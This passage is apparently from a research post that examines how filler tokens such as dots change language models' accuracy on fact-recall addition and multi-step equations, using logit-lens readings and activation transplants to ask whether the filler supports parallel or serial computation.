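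The small gain on two-fact addition is the net result of larger changes in both directions. With counting filler, about 9% of the questions went from wrong to right, so around 6% must have gone from right to wrong. The filler may have helped with recall but left the addition that combines the two facts as unreliable as before. That can't be the whole explanation, because one-fact questions also require an addition, and DeepSeek V3 gained 18 points on those.

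Comparing these two tasks also gives a rough version of the GPT-3.5 load test. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 scored 54% with one fact to recall and 21% with two. The second look-up therefore seems to lower accuracy considerably, even though it should need no extra depth. But some of the difference may be due to easier one-fact questions, which included ages and other facts and excluded any the model didn't know.

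The equation results are consistent with the depth limit, because DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the equations without filler, so the whole chain can fit into one forward pass. The logit lens also shows this. Without filler, the intermediate values appear at the answer position, with the early steps in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots, they keep the same layer order but are spread across the dots. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it. So the dots seem to spread out the ordinary single-pass calculation rather than replace written steps.

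Extra positions could make such a chain more reliable in several ways. Different dots could repeat the same step, so that one failure matters less. Several positions could also search at once for the right definitions among irrelevant ones. The model could also combine the steps in the example into 4x − 71, where x is the starting value of 50. It probably doesn't rely on that shortcut alone, because the middle value, 79 in the example, is among the top two numbers for 82% of correctly answered questions. The gain could also come partly from changes in attention unrelated to the question, as in Qwen3-235B, but the transplants show that the dots' contents matter too.

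The claim that filler helps only with parallel tasks is therefore too strong. Filler can also help with a chain of steps that fits within the model's layers, though not with one that needs more layers than the model has. The size of the gain from filler doesn't, on its own, show whether a model has split a task into independent parts.

A better test would start with the tree and chain expressions of seven operations each. The experimenter would lengthen the chains until the model fails without filler, then add dots. If filler only provides room for parallel computation, accuracy may rise on chains the model sometimes solves, but beyond some length no number of dots should help. Adding dots should keep helping for longer on wider trees of the same depth.

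### Does one dot after another mean one step after another?

The first addend appears in the early dots and the second in later ones, but this order doesn't show that the model looks them up one after the other. The model processes all the dots in a prompt together, so two facts can form at the second and eighth dots in the same layers. The two look-ups would then be concurrent in the same way as two sums computed at two brackets.

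This remains true when the model writes the dots itself. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, produced its own filler in 71% of attempts when the researchers asked it not to reason in words. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 39.2%, and 25 counting tokens raised it to 45.8%. When the model writes the filler, each token takes its own forward pass. But a dot doesn't carry a subresult back to the bottom layer, so the longest chain of dependent steps is the same as if the dots had been in the prompt.

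The two atomic numbers in two-fact addition are clearly distinct subresults, and the task doesn't make either depend on the other. The model could still have made the second look-up depend on the first, because late dots attend to earlier ones. To test for this, a researcher could change the first element and check whether the reading of the second number stays the same.

We still don't know whether the look-ups overlap. The logit lens shows where each number is readable in the upper layers, but the number may have formed well before that. The transplants replace the saved vectors in every layer, so they can't show the order either. Repeating the transplants a few layers at a time, as in the layer comparison for the two bracketed sums, would show whether both addends start to affect the answer in the same layers.
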